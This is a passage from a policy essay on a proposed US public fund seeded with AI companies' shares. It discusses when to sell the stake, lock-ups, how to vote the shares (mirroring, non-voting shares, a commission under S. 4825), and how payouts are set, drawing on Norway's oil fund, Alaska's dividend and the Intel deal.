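The extra risk of holding one company's shares brings no extra return on average, because investors can avoid it by diversifying. Over the past century, most American stocks returned less over their lifetimes than Treasury bills, which are safe short-term government debt, and about 4 percent of companies account for the whole market's gain above that. OpenAI may well turn out to be in that 4 percent, but a fund that owned the whole market would hold the winners without guessing which they were. Donations of shares from several AI companies would reduce the risk less than the number of companies suggests, since bad news about the industry would hit all of them at once.

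A promise to hold the shares also benefits the company. Other shareholders would never have to worry about the government suddenly selling its large holding, and investors would see that Washington had a reason to keep the company healthy. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026), an analysis for large institutional investors, raised the possibility that the stake is a "pre-IPO de-risking instrument", meaning a way to reassure buyers before OpenAI first sells shares to the public. When the analysis appeared in July, OpenAI expected to lose roughly $14 billion in 2026 and was considering delaying its listing to 2027.

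Existing shareholders who give away 5 percent of a company keep 95 percent, so they break even if the gift raises the company's value by a little over 5 percent. A government that promised never to sell its shares could plausibly have that effect on a company whose biggest risks are political. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company thinks of the offer this way.

The fund's later purchases also matter, because OpenAI's outline would let it invest in AI companies. When a fund buys listed shares from another investor, the company gets no cash, though the extra demand supports the share price. When the fund buys newly issued shares or joins a private funding round, the money goes to the company. A fund that accepted OpenAI's shares and then spent its income on OpenAI's next funding round would be returning part of the gift.

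### What speaks for holding

AI shares may keep rising after a fund sells them. In January 2019 the Japanese investor SoftBank sold its stake of almost 5 percent in Nvidia for less than $4 billion. By late 2025 the same shares would have been worth more than $200 billion. If OpenAI reached a valuation of $3 trillion, a fund that had sold its 5 percent stake at today's price would have missed out on $107 billion, and newspapers would report it widely.

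This shows how much a seller can lose, but not that holding is the better choice. SoftBank also held shares in many companies that did badly, and OpenAI's $852 billion valuation already reflects a lot of optimism.

A better argument for holding the shares is that they act as insurance. If AI takes many people's jobs and makes its owners very rich, AI shares would pay out most when workers need the money most. If AI disappoints, the shares fall, but people still have their wages. An ordinary investor would not reason this way, but a fund for all citizens should, since most of them live on their pay. But nobody knows which companies would collect the profits. The gains might go to chipmakers, to the businesses that replace their staff, or, if competition drives prices down, mostly to customers. So the insurance argument supports holding a broad basket of companies that stand to gain from AI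 rather than one developer's stock.

Some people want the state to hold shares for influence. *Lead, Own, Share* (Matrice Jacobine, 2025) argues that public ownership, including stakes in leading AI developers, can shape how the technology develops. A fund that sells its shares loses its votes, but the state can still hold shares outside the fund. In Norway, a ministry holds the state's stake in Equinor, while the oil fund invests elsewhere. The US government could likewise hold a small strategic stake in its own name, so that nobody's yearly payment depended on it.

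### Ways to reduce the holding

The simplest method is for Congress to set the dates and amounts of sales in advance by law. A funder then gains nothing by lobbying the trustees to wait, and other investors can see the sales coming. But the fund will sometimes sell at a bad price.

The Treasury has sold large shareholdings before. After the 2008 financial crisis it held 7.7 billion shares in Citigroup, about 27 percent of the bank. In March 2010 it announced that it would sell them over the year under a prewritten trading plan, and by December it had sold them all, making a total profit of about $12 billion on the rescue. It took much longer to sell its General Motors shares. Officials faced pressure to wait for a price that would repay taxpayers in full, but when the Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, it had still lost more than $10 billion. The two companies had very different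 prospects, so the comparison proves little about timing, but the Citigroup sale shows that a government can sell a very large block of shares in an orderly way.

Swapping the fund's AI shares with pension funds and asset managers for a mix of other shares would be quicker. The best time would be when the company joins a major stock index, because funds that track the index then have to buy its shares. A bank could also pay the fund the return on an index in exchange for the return on the AI shares. This contract depends on the bank staying solvent, though, and $42.6 billion is a lot for any one bank to take on.

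Funders will find it harder to influence what the fund buys next if it follows an index. According to the Norwegian government, about 97 percent of the value of Norway's fund comes from the money paid in and the return on the index that the Ministry of Finance chose. The managers' own choices account for the rest. An AI fund would lose little by giving its managers similarly narrow discretion, and they would have few ways to do favors for funders.

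The law could also forbid the fund to buy more of its funders' shares. A complete ban would prevent the fund from propping up funders' share prices or quietly rescuing them, but it would leave the fund without some of the largest companies in the market. A narrower rule would let the fund hold funders' listed shares in the same proportion as the index, but forbid it to buy newly issued shares or take part in private rounds. If OpenAI listed at $852 billion, it would make up less than 1 percent of the value of the world's listed shares.

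When Congress designed Social Security in 1935, officials debated whether to invest the program's reserves in stocks and corporate bonds. Republican Senator Arthur Vandenberg worried about the economic power this would give Washington. According to the Hoover Institution, the compromise limited the reserves to special Treasury securities. An AI fund could likewise sell its shares and hold government debt. This would protect the fund from the companies, but citizens would no longer own a share of the economy's growth, which is the reason for having the fund.

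### A five-year sale of the OpenAI stake

Suppose the fund sells a fifth of its original OpenAI shares at the end of each year and puts the money into a broad index. For simplicity, assume that the index stays flat and the fund pays nothing out. The table compares a steady OpenAI share price with one that halves during the second year and stays there. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| End of year | Sale, steady price | OpenAI shares left | OpenAI's share of the fund | Sale, price halves | OpenAI shares left | OpenAI's share of the fund |
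|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 34.1 | 80% | 8.5 | 34.1 | 80% |
| 2 | 8.5 | 25.6 | 60% | 4.3 | 12.8 | 50% |
| 3 | 8.5 | 17.0 | 40% | 4.3 | 8.5 | 33% |
| 4 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 20% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 17% |
| 5 | 8.5 | 0 | 0% | 4.3 | 0 | 0% |

After the fall the fund has $25.6 billion, a loss of 40 percent. If it had sold nothing, it would have $21.3 billion. Five years of orderly selling saves only about $4 billion because the fund has sold just one block by the second year. The index would probably fall too, since the largest technology companies make up a big part of it. If it fell by 20 percent at the same time, the fund would have about $23.9 billion.

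Selling faster protects much more of the fund's value. A fund that sold half its stake in the first year would still have $32 billion after the same fall. But if OpenAI's price doubled in the second year instead, that fund would have $63.9 billion, compared with $76.7 billion on the five-year schedule and $85.2 billion if it had sold nothing.

If a company's shares will either double or halve in value and today's price is fair, the fall must be twice as likely as the rise. Let *p* be the chance of doubling. A fair price means that 2*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 1, so *p* is one third. Holding and selling then have the same average result, even though the possible gain is larger than the possible loss, and selling narrows the range of outcomes. Only someone who knows that the price is too low should expect to do better by holding, and a public fund has no reason to think it knows more than the people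 who set the price.

Even a fund that wants to keep all its shares would have to sell some, because it receives almost no dividends. A 5 percent yearly payout would require selling about 5 percent of its stake each year, leaving about 77 percent after five years.

For a listed company of OpenAI's size, the market could easily absorb the sales in the table, which come to about $34 million per trading day. Shares in such companies usually trade at a rate of a billion dollars a day or more. But if the fund in S. 4825, Senator Sanders's bill, sold its $7 trillion of shares over five years, it would put $1.4 trillion on the market every year, several times the most that companies have ever raised from American stock-market listings in a year. That fund would have to sell over decades, and in the meantime it would be a long-term holder whether or not Congress intended it.

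### Lock-ups and unlisted shares

The fund may have to delay its first sale because of a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period after a company lists its shares. Insiders and early investors usually sign one with the banks running the listing, most often for 180 days. If Anthropic's insiders accepted the usual term in November 2026, they can't sell until about mid-May 2027. A company could ask the public fund to sign the same promise, which would be reasonable, or a much longer one, which would make it a captive shareholder. In the example above, a lock-up that prevented the first year's sale would expose the whole stake to the fall and cost the fund another $4 billion.

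The law should let the fund accept only the same lock-up that other large holders sign. It should start the sale schedule on the date of the transfer, so that when a lock-up ends, the fund sells the missed blocks over the next few months. Selling them all on the first day would be a mistake, because insiders tend to sell then too.

OpenAI may not list its shares for some time, but private companies occasionally organize sales in which shareholders can sell their stock. In one such sale in October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock to investors at a valuation of $500 billion. The fund's yearly block in the example is larger than that whole sale, so with an unlisted company the fund would have to sell more slowly or accept a discount. Congress could require the company to include the fund in every such sale, in proportion to its holding. It could also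 require the company to buy the shares back itself, but a company that loses billions of dollars a year might not have the cash.

The fund must also value any unlisted stake, and an error can harm the fund because its payout depends on that value. Suppose the fund's shares are officially valued at $42.6 billion and it pays out 5 percent, or $2.1 billion, but buyers will pay only 70 percent of the official valuation. The fund would have to sell about 7 percent of its shares to raise the money, and it would be depleted faster than intended.

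A low estimate of the shares' value is available because US tax rules push private companies to have their ordinary shares appraised, usually at least once a year, before they grant stock options to employees. These appraisals typically come out well below the price in the latest funding round. The company pays the appraiser and prefers a low figure for its employees' options, so the fund would need its own appraiser too. The fund could base its payouts on the lower of the two estimates and publish both.

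### Norway invests abroad and Alaska tried investing at home

Norway has in effect been selling one large state-owned asset, its undersea oil, over many years and investing the proceeds in shares and bonds in many countries. In its white paper *Energy Stocks in the Government Pension Fund Global* (2019), the Ministry of Finance expected Norway to extract about 60 percent of the remaining oil, by value, over the following decade or so and move the money into the fund.

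Norway's oil fund invests only abroad, and its mandate rules out Norwegian companies, Norwegian property and anything priced in kroner. Spending oil money at home could have driven up wages and the currency and hurt other Norwegian industries. A fund that bought Norwegian shares would also have faced constant requests from local companies and the politicians who represent them. A separate and much smaller state fund invests in Norway.

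An American fund that copied Norway's rule and invested only abroad could not hold shares in OpenAI, Nvidia or any other domestic funder, which would settle most of the problems in this section. But it would give up far more of the market than Norway's fund does. Norwegian companies are a tiny part of the world's stock market and American ones are more than half of it, so the US fund would miss most of the companies it was supposed to give citizens a share in. Excluding only the funders would let it invest in the other American companies.

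Norway also limits its fund's stake in any one company, to 10 percent of the voting shares in most cases. The cap stops the fund from controlling companies, but it wouldn't limit how much of an AI fund's money is in one company. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would comply even if the fund owned nothing else. Norway's rule on unlisted shares would matter more. The fund can't buy them unless the company's board has said that it plans to list, so its managers could not have joined most of OpenAI's funding rounds.

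After Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976, politicians argued for four years over whether it should be an ordinary investor or a development bank that lent to Alaskan businesses. In 1980 the legislature made it an ordinary investor, but the statute directs the trustees to invest in Alaska when the expected return and risk are comparable to those available elsewhere.

For decades this had little effect, until the board under Craig Richards started its in-state program. The board hired two investment firms, Barings and the Anchorage-based McKinley Capital, and gave each about $100 million. McKinley invested some of its money in Peter Pan Seafood, an old Alaska fish processor that a group of investors bought at the end of 2020. After prices for Alaskan fish collapsed, Peter Pan ran out of money in 2024 and left fishermen unpaid.

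The program as a whole has also disappointed so far, but it involved only about 0.3 percent of the fund, and it may yet recover, since private investments often lose money in their early years. The fish business went bad across the whole state at once, so the fund lost money just as coastal towns lost jobs and tax revenue. A fund that invests in local businesses tends to lose money when the local economy is doing badly. An AI fund that bought stakes in American data centers or AI startups would run the same risk in a downturn, and its managers would also have to turn down members of Congress who wanted projects in their districts.

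### Norway's argument over oil shares

In November 2017 Norges Bank advised the government to remove oil and gas companies from the index the fund follows. They made up 6 percent of the index, or about $37 billion, according to Oman Observer's *Norway's $1tn wealth fund proposes to drop oil, gas stocks from index*. The bank's reason was purely financial. Norway still had oil in the ground, and if the price collapsed permanently, the state would lose revenue just as its oil shares fell.

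Environmental groups, including Greenpeace, welcomed the plan. The oil industry was surprisingly relaxed. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, which lobbied for Shell, Total and Exxon, noted that the proposal had no effect on the terms for drilling off Norway. The head of the largest oil workers' union said he hoped it wouldn't put off foreign investors (both reactions reported by Energy Voice).

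The government then asked three outside experts, led by the economist Øystein Thøgersen, for a second opinion. In August 2018 they recommended keeping the shares. They argued that a fund that departs from market weights has to expect a lower return or higher risk (BusinessLIVE, *Norway's wealth fund dropping oil and gas stocks isn't popular*, 2018). They also estimated that if the oil price fell permanently, having sold the shares would offset only about 1 percent of the state's lost revenue. Norges Bank stood by its advice to sell. Its deputy governor, Egil Matsen, told Bloomberg that a fall in the oil price is "when the state would need revenue the most" (*World's Biggest Wealth Fund Sticks to Oil Divestment Push*).

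In March 2019 the finance ministry settled on a compromise in which the fund would drop companies that only explore for and produce oil, but keep the big integrated ones such as Shell and Exxon, which also refine and sell fuel. The ministry reasoned that these companies would build much of the world's new renewable energy. Sony Kapoor, who ran the think tank Re-Define, called the decision a victory for "Big Oil lobbying" (AOG Digital's *Norway Fund to Sell E&P Firms*). He may be right, but the outcome is not good evidence of lobbying, because the experts had already reached a conclusion even more favorable to the oil companies on financial grounds.

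Parliament approved the plan that June, but the exclusion then shrank again. In March the ministry had said it would cover 134 companies worth about 70 billion kroner. Over the summer FTSE Russell, the private firm that maintains the index, reorganized its categories, and on Norges Bank's advice the ministry applied the ban only to a new category of crude oil producers. That left 95 companies worth 54 billion kroner, or 0.8 percent of the fund's equity index (Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Decision on the definition of upstream oil and gas companies* (2019)), less than a seventh of what the bank had originally asked to remove.

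An AI fund would face the same argument, since the federal government already collects taxes from AI companies and their employees. Thøgersen's group had a good case for keeping Norway's oil shares because they were such a small part of the fund, but that case doesn't apply to a fund that holds little besides AI shares. The episode also suggests that a ban on buying shares is harder to narrow if it names the funders than if it covers "AI companies". Once a data company, a chipmaker and a car manufacturer all sell AI, whoever defines that term could move a great deal of money.

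### Norway suspends its ethical exclusions

Norway's fund also sells its shares in companies on ethical grounds, such as human rights abuses or severe environmental damage. Until late 2025, an independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and advised the central bank, which usually followed the advice and published the reasons for its decisions. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery, because Israel's military used the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department objected.

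The council was also looking into technology companies. A United Nations expert had named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon for supplying cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. In a speech on October 23, Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg argued that the fund could "hardly remain a global index fund" without the world's largest companies (IPE). The fund's six largest holdings, all technology companies, made up around 10 percent of its value. Stoltenberg told Bloomberg that the Caterpillar decision risked becoming a template for selling up to $230 billion of tech shares (*Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause*, 2025).

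On November 4 parliament suspended ethical exclusions, with the votes of the two largest center-right opposition parties. Under the temporary rules, the council may pass its concerns to Norges Bank but may not recommend a sale, and the bank may talk to companies and vote its shares but may not exclude companies on ethical grounds (Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025)). As of May 2026, the fund had made no ethical divestments since the suspension.

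Norwegians disagree about why the government suspended the fund's ethics rules. Opposition politicians suspected fear of President Trump, since more than half of the fund's assets are in the United States, where the authorities could in theory seize them. The government strenuously denies this, according to Fouche, a Reuters correspondent in Oslo. But Stoltenberg also acknowledged American displeasure over Caterpillar, so both worries probably played a part. Arild Hermstad, leader of the Greens, complained in The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025) that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want". No source describes Amazon, Microsoft or Alphabet asking for any of this. Norway's budget was reason enough, since the government estimates that the fund will pay for about 27 percent of central government spending in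 2026, more than the nearly 20 percent it often quoted in earlier years.

The review committee, led by former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, delivered its report on October 15, 2026. It proposed that the council keep investigating companies but no longer recommend what to do about them. Norges Bank would normally first use its position as a shareholder to try to change a company's behavior, and exclude the company only if that failed (NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026)). Most of the public anger was over the committee's proposal to let the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies.

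Two less noticed proposals matter more for an AI fund. Before excluding a company, Norges Bank would have to consider whether the fund could remain broad and diversified, and how the company's home country might react. Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, an opinion piece in a Norwegian engineering magazine, calls the first proposal "too big to exclude". The committee set no size threshold for this rule, and Schjerva points out that it would protect companies more as they grew more powerful. Defenders of the rule would answer that a fund that pays for a quarter of the budget can't ignore what a sale would cost.

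None of this is law yet. The government has to consult the public, make its own proposal and take it to parliament, where its usual allies on the left have condemned the report (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026). The temporary rules stay in force until then.

Norway's fund has thousands of holdings and no company pays it in shares, yet the seven biggest American technology companies make up more than 15 percent of its equity holdings. Selling an AI fund's donated stock down to index weight would therefore weaken its ties to the largest AI companies but not remove them, because those companies also dominate the index. Congress could go further and permanently bar the fund from holding any funder's shares. The fund would then trail the market badly in a year when AI shares soared, and it would take a law that was very hard to amend to keep the trustees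 from buying back in.

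## Who votes the shares

Until the fund sells a company's shares, someone has to vote them or decide not to. Shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders also vote on mergers, charter changes, and proposals from the board or other shareholders. They don't run the company day to day, and would not normally vote on when to release an AI model or how many people to lay off. Norges Bank Investment Management, the division of Norway's central bank that runs the oil fund, published its votes on all 14 items at Tesla's November 2025 meeting. The items included three board seats, a very large pay award for Elon Musk, the choice of auditor, a report on child labor, and a proposal that Tesla invest in Musk's AI company, xAI.

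Ordinary shareholders have less say at OpenAI than at most companies, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. A fund with 5 percent of the ordinary shares could probably vote on some mergers and charter changes, but not on who runs the company.

### What 5 percent and 50 percent can decide

A shareholder with 5 percent of the votes changes a result only when everyone else is almost evenly split. A shareholder with 50 percent can block any proposal and can nearly always pass one, because some of the other shareholders won't vote. The table shows what percentage of the other shareholders' votes it would take to defeat a management proposal if all shares are voted.

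| Fund's holding | Fund votes with management | Fund stays neutral | Fund votes against management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 52.6% | 50% | 47.4% |
| 20 percent | 62.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 50 percent | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The main danger with a 5 percent stake is that the company quietly keeps the votes because they seem too few to fight over, whereas a 50 percent stake gives control of the company to whoever directs the fund's votes.

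Even a small shareholder has some influence besides its votes, such as the ability to put proposals on the ballot. Texas, where Tesla is incorporated, lets companies reserve that right for holders of $1 million of stock or 3 percent of the votes, whichever is less, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws*. A $43 billion stake would easily qualify. When the shareholder is also the government that regulates the company, managers will pay attention to its opinions however few votes it has.

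### Promising the votes to management

The US government has already accepted the worst of the available arrangements for its shares in Intel. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), which notified investors of the August 2025 deal, states that the Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and for any proposal the board recommends, and against everything else. The department can vote freely only if the vote concerns a breach of the agreement, would end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government, or would stop Intel from meeting its obligations under the deal. It also doesn't have to cast a vote that would break the law. Intel added in its press release that the government would have no seat on the board and no special right to information.

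The government's 9.9 percent stake in Intel has votes, although the blogger betterthanrandom describes it in *Wind of change* as having none. The government has promised those votes to management, which is worse for Intel's other shareholders than if the stake had no votes. In that case, investors who wanted to replace a failing board would need half of the votes cast. Under the agreement, they need about 55.5 percent of the votes that the government doesn't control, even if the government agrees with them. Intel warned investors in a filing that the clause "will reduce the voting influence of other stockholders".

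The exceptions protect the government's deal and do little for the public. Officials could vote as they liked on a shareholder proposal to end Intel's defense work, but they would have to vote against a proposal for a safety review if the board opposed it.

Limiting the government's votes made sense because investors needed to trust that Washington wouldn't start running Intel. But a neutral voting rule would have reassured them just as well without helping the incumbent directors. A law on an AI fund should forbid the fund from agreeing to vote with management. Otherwise a company could give the fund 5 percent of its shares and still control their votes.

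### Mirrored voting and shares without votes

Mirrored voting means casting the fund's votes in the same proportions as all other shareholders cast theirs. If the others vote 60 to 40 for a merger, the fund splits its votes 60 to 40 too. Officials don't decide how the shares are voted, so nobody gains by lobbying them about votes.

Mirroring leaves the result as it would have been without the fund, but it makes every other large shareholder more powerful. A founder normally needs just over half of a company's shares to be certain of winning a vote. If a fund with 5 percent of the shares mirrors, the founder needs just over 47.5 percent. If the fund has 50 percent, the founder needs just over 25 percent, so a single private owner could control a company that is half publicly owned.

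The fund can reduce this problem by copying only the votes of shareholders who are not directors, executives or founders. In Tesla's 2025 vote on Elon Musk's pay, for example, about 75 percent of the votes approved the award, and Texas law let Musk vote his own stake of roughly 15 percent, according to Outlook Business' *Tesla Shareholders Approve Elon Musk’s Record $1 Tn Pay Package*. If Musk voted all those shares in favor, support among everyone else was at most about 71 percent. The award would still have passed without his votes, but a fund that copied the full count would have been partly copying Musk.

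Mirroring other shareholders' votes would be harder at an unlisted company like OpenAI. Investors in private companies often approve decisions by signing a written consent, with no meeting and no published count, so the law would have to make the company report who had voted and how.

Donating shares that carry no votes has the same effect as mirroring while the fund holds them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, already has a class of non-voting stock that anyone can buy. But if the fund sold its shares, the buyers would have no votes either, so the founders would keep control of the company permanently. A better rule would suspend the votes while the fund owns the shares and restore them to whoever buys them.

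A fund can affect the outcome of a vote even by not voting. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, a merger generally needs the approval of a majority of all voting shares, not just those that vote. A fund that held half the shares and never voted would block every such merger. The law therefore has to leave suspended shares out of the total.

### Outside managers and the Thrift Savings Plan

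The US government has run a very large stock portfolio for decades without letting officials vote the shares. The portfolio is part of the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement savings program for federal employees and members of the military, which has 7.3 million accounts. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* bars the plan's board, its executive director, other government agencies, federal employees, and members of Congress from voting the plan's securities. Congress included the ban in the 1986 law that created the plan.

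BlackRock and State Street, the two firms that manage the plan's stock funds, vote the shares under their own policies. An outside firm, Institutional Shareholder Services, audits whether they follow those policies, but not whether the policies are good for federal employees. The Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board Members* (2026) for July record that the auditor found no departures in the first quarter of the year.

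For an AI fund, this arrangement would keep the votes away from politicians but might not keep them away from funders. *US proxy voting trends 2025 in review* found that every year the ten largest American asset managers, including the plan's two, supported company management more often than the next 40 firms did. They may honestly think this is good for shareholders, but big managers also do business with the companies they vote on. BlackRock, for example, invests in data centers through a venture with Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. BlackRock and State Street are already among the largest shareholders of most listed American companies, so giving them the fund's votes too would concentrate power in very few hands.

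Delegating the votes has not ended political disputes over them either. In November 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed barring the managers from voting the plan's shares, to stop them from supporting causes he objects to (Ballotpedia's *Senator proposes limits on proxy voting in federal retirement plan (2025)* (2025)). An AI fund would attract more such complaints because its holdings would be larger and more controversial. It could answer some of them by writing and publishing its own voting policy and hiring a manager only to carry it out.

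### Norway's published votes

Norway's fund casts its own votes, and did so at 10,873 meetings in 2025, according to IPE. Its staff follow published guidelines, announce their votes five days before each meeting where practicable, and give reasons when they oppose a company's board (Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting*).

At Tesla's 2025 meeting, Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted against Elon Musk's pay award, which could be worth $1 trillion. It objected to the award's size, the dilution of other shareholders, and the company's dependence on one person. It also voted against two directors, under a guideline on boards that don't act in shareholders' interests. But the fund owned only a little over 1 percent of Tesla (Sharecast News' *Tesla investor NBIM votes against $1trn pay package for Musk*), and the other shareholders approved the award and both directors.

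A year later, The News International's *Norway’s wealth fund set to vote against Musk’s Tesla pay package again* (2026) reported on November 28 that the fund would again oppose Musk's pay, this time for 2025, while supporting him as a director. Tesla's shareholders approved the pay in a nonbinding vote on December 3 and reelected Musk for three years, according to the Chinese financial news report *特斯拉股东批准2025年高管薪酬咨询性议案，登霍尔姆留任董事会主席，称与SpaceX尚未达成合并协议* (2026) from 金融界.

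These votes can still be useful when they lose. In 2024 Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, began announcing its own votes five days ahead. Its *Update to voting procedures* cites research on the oil fund as evidence that early announcements can rally other shareholders. Early announcements also make private pressure harder, because a fund that changes its mind after a call from the company has to do so in public. Musk once turned down an invitation from Nicolai Tangen, the oil fund's chief executive, over the fund's votes on his pay, and the fund went on voting against him.

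Norway's fund can safely announce its votes at Tesla because Tesla doesn't pay into the fund, Norway doesn't regulate Tesla's main business, and the fund's stake is too small to give the Norwegian government control of the company. If a US fund announced its votes at OpenAI, it would be speaking for OpenAI's regulator, and other investors might follow it out of fear. Published guidelines also leave room for judgment. Norway's fund supported 73 shareholder proposals on green issues in 2025, down from 160 the year before, a drop its manager linked to more polarized markets.

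### A public commission under S. 4825

Senator Sanders's bill would use the fund's votes to change how AI companies behave. Under the U.S. Senate text, the commission would vote all the fund's shares and use those votes to put its representatives on each company's board, in "the largest number" the shares allow. Sanders had described the plan in the *New York Times* as giving the public equal representation on each board, but under a literal reading of the bill, the commission would take every seat. Most American companies fill each seat with whichever candidate gets the most votes, so someone with half the shares would win every seat unless all the other shareholders voted for the same rival.

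The commission would have to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't rank these goals or specify whose solvency it means, and a good return for citizens is not among them. If a company wanted to replace 10,000 employees with its own AI models, the commission could legally vote against the plan to protect the workers or for it to keep the company solvent. Such broad goals would make it hard to prove that commissioners had voted to please a president or a company.

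Directors normally owe a duty to the company and its shareholders, who can sue them for breaking it. The bill would let the commission's representatives pursue the five goals even at the company's expense, and nobody could challenge them in court. The whole board would have the same protection for decisions that advanced the goals. Public directors need some protection of this kind to put safety ahead of profit, but this version would leave private shareholders with very little recourse.

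The disclosure rules are weaker than Norway's. The commission would publish its votes quarterly, after casting them. It would also report each year on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company. But another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner, so the report as drafted would cover nobody. The drafters presumably meant the fund's representatives and could fix this with a few words.

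The American Action Forum objects to giving rival companies directors with the same instructions, citing Section 8 of the Clayton Act, the antitrust law against shared directors. It also expects the companies' other directors to go along with the government's representatives for fear of retribution, and worries that companies would use their public directors to lobby for rules that keep out new rivals.

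The commission could appoint different people to each company's board, which would answer the narrowest version of the objection. But US antitrust officials have argued that one investor's representatives on two competing boards can break the same law. Index fund managers already vote shares in all the big AI companies without putting their own staff on the boards, and economists disagree about whether this weakens competition. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public shareholding more generally, arguing that the real question is whether the public will have any meaningful say over how a few companies remake work and public debate. Their argument is a reason to want public influence, but it doesn't answer the Forum's point about competition.

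The bill's ban on coordinating competitors covers even votes that merely have that effect, but it names no enforcer and no penalty. If a court did enforce it strictly, the ban could also defeat one of the bill's purposes, promoting public safety, because a commission that made every AI company delay its next model until the model had passed certain tests would be coordinating competitors. Congress would do better to put industry-wide safety rules in legislation, which would also bind companies the fund doesn't own, and limit the commission to matters that concern one company at a time.

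The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier would not rely on shareholder votes as the main way to control AI. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that a government that owned half of Nvidia would want to sell as many chips as Nvidia's other owners do. They would instead tax AI companies for revenue and influence them through a "public option", AI models that public institutions build and run. Private companies would then have to match or beat the public models to win customers. Sanders and Schneier give the example of Apertus, a model that Swiss universities trained on a public supercomputer with properly licensed data.

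They concede that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A public model could still set a standard for privacy or openness, but most customers won't switch to a much weaker product, and a public model at the frontier would cost billions of dollars. Their evidence against shareholder control is also mixed. They point out that Norway's oil fund has not made oil companies greener, but with stakes of 1 or 2 percent it could hardly have done so. Congress can use Norway's experience to predict the effect of a 5 percent stake in OpenAI, but it can learn very little from it about a 50 percent stake.

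### Matching the rule to the size of the holding

Norway's system works well if the fund owns a broad index, with a percent or two of each company. The fund's votes can't control any company, and published guidelines make it harder for companies to bargain over those votes. Letting outside managers vote under their own policies, as the Thrift Savings Plan does, costs less but gives the public less say.

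For a donated stake of around 5 percent in a company that the government regulates, mirrored voting that leaves out insiders looks safer. The public gives up very little, since 5 percent rarely decides a vote, and neither officials nor the company can use the votes as a favor. The fund should vote in its own interest only on proposals that would reduce the value or rights of its shares in particular, such as creating a new class of stock that ranks ahead of them.

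When a fund holds between about 10 and 30 percent of a company's votes, mirroring how other shareholders vote starts to give founders noticeably more power. A fund of this size could make its own choice on a few major decisions, such as mergers and moves abroad, and mirror the other shareholders on everything else. Lower Saxony, Volkswagen's home state, has long had a similar power. It holds about 20 percent of the votes, and major decisions need more than 80 percent, so it can block them without running the company. The list of decisions has to be short, because a state with a veto will be tempted to use it to protect local factories. The rule should change automatically as the fund sells its shares.

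A fund that holds 50 percent of a company's shares has no neutral way to vote them. Voting with management would make the board impossible to remove, and mirroring the other shareholders' votes could give control to someone with barely a quarter of the shares. The remaining option is a commission. It should have narrower goals than those in S. 4825, announce its votes in advance, and be allowed to fill only a minority of board seats unless Congress intends the government to run the company. If Congress wants only the money, it should take a smaller stake or collect the tax in cash.

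## Who gets paid, how much and in what form

Few citizens will follow how a fund votes its shares, but almost all will notice what it pays. Senator Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would leave Congress to choose who gets the money. OpenAI suggested only that the returns could go directly to citizens. A company with no say over the fund's investments or votes could still gain a lot from decisions about who gets paid, how much and in what form.

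### How a funder could steer the payouts

Donors usually want to choose who benefits. In December 2025 Michael Dell, whose company sells servers for AI data centers, and his wife Susan pledged $6.25 billion to Trump Accounts, the federal savings program for children. They chose children aged ten or under who were born too early for the government's $1,000 deposit and live in areas with a median household income below $150,000. About 25 million children would get $250 each.

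Few people would object to that choice, but Congress didn't make it. Under the law behind the accounts, a charity that gives to the program at large can select children only by birth year or region and has to pay everyone in the group the same amount. A company's foundation could still favor the states where the company wants to build data centers.

Anthropic prefers accounts that give priority to workers whose jobs AI threatens, which would require someone to list those jobs. Anthropic also publishes some of the best-known data on which occupations use AI. If Congress relied on a funder's data to make the list, the funder would influence who got paid, even if nobody intended it.

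The US Constitution limits how governments can divide the money. Alaska's first dividend law, passed in 1980, paid residents according to how long they had lived in the state. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 for violating the guarantee of equal protection, as the Alaska Supreme Court recounted, and the state then paid everyone $1,000. That guarantee binds only governments, so a trust set up by a company could favor whomever its deed named.

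A funder could also gain influence by choosing when people are paid. Alaska pays most of its dividends in October, a few weeks before the general election in even-numbered years. It added an energy payment to the dividend in 2022, 2024 and 2026, all election years, but not in 2023 or 2025. The 2026 supplement was $200, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Wars had pushed up the state's oil revenue in 2022 and 2026, which could explain the supplements in those years, and three payments are too few to prove a motive. A company that could choose its payment dates could give out cash just before a product launch or a vote on its regulation. Fixing the payment date in law would prevent this.

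Whoever runs the payment system learns who the recipients are and how to reach them. In Alaska a state agency takes dividend applications, checks eligibility, pursues fraud and sends the money. In 2016 Alaskans approved a measure that also uses the applications to register adults to vote, unless they opt out (Ballotpedia's *Alaska Ballot Measures*). An AI company could offer to run the payments for free through its own app, and would get verified identities, bank details and millions of new accounts in return.

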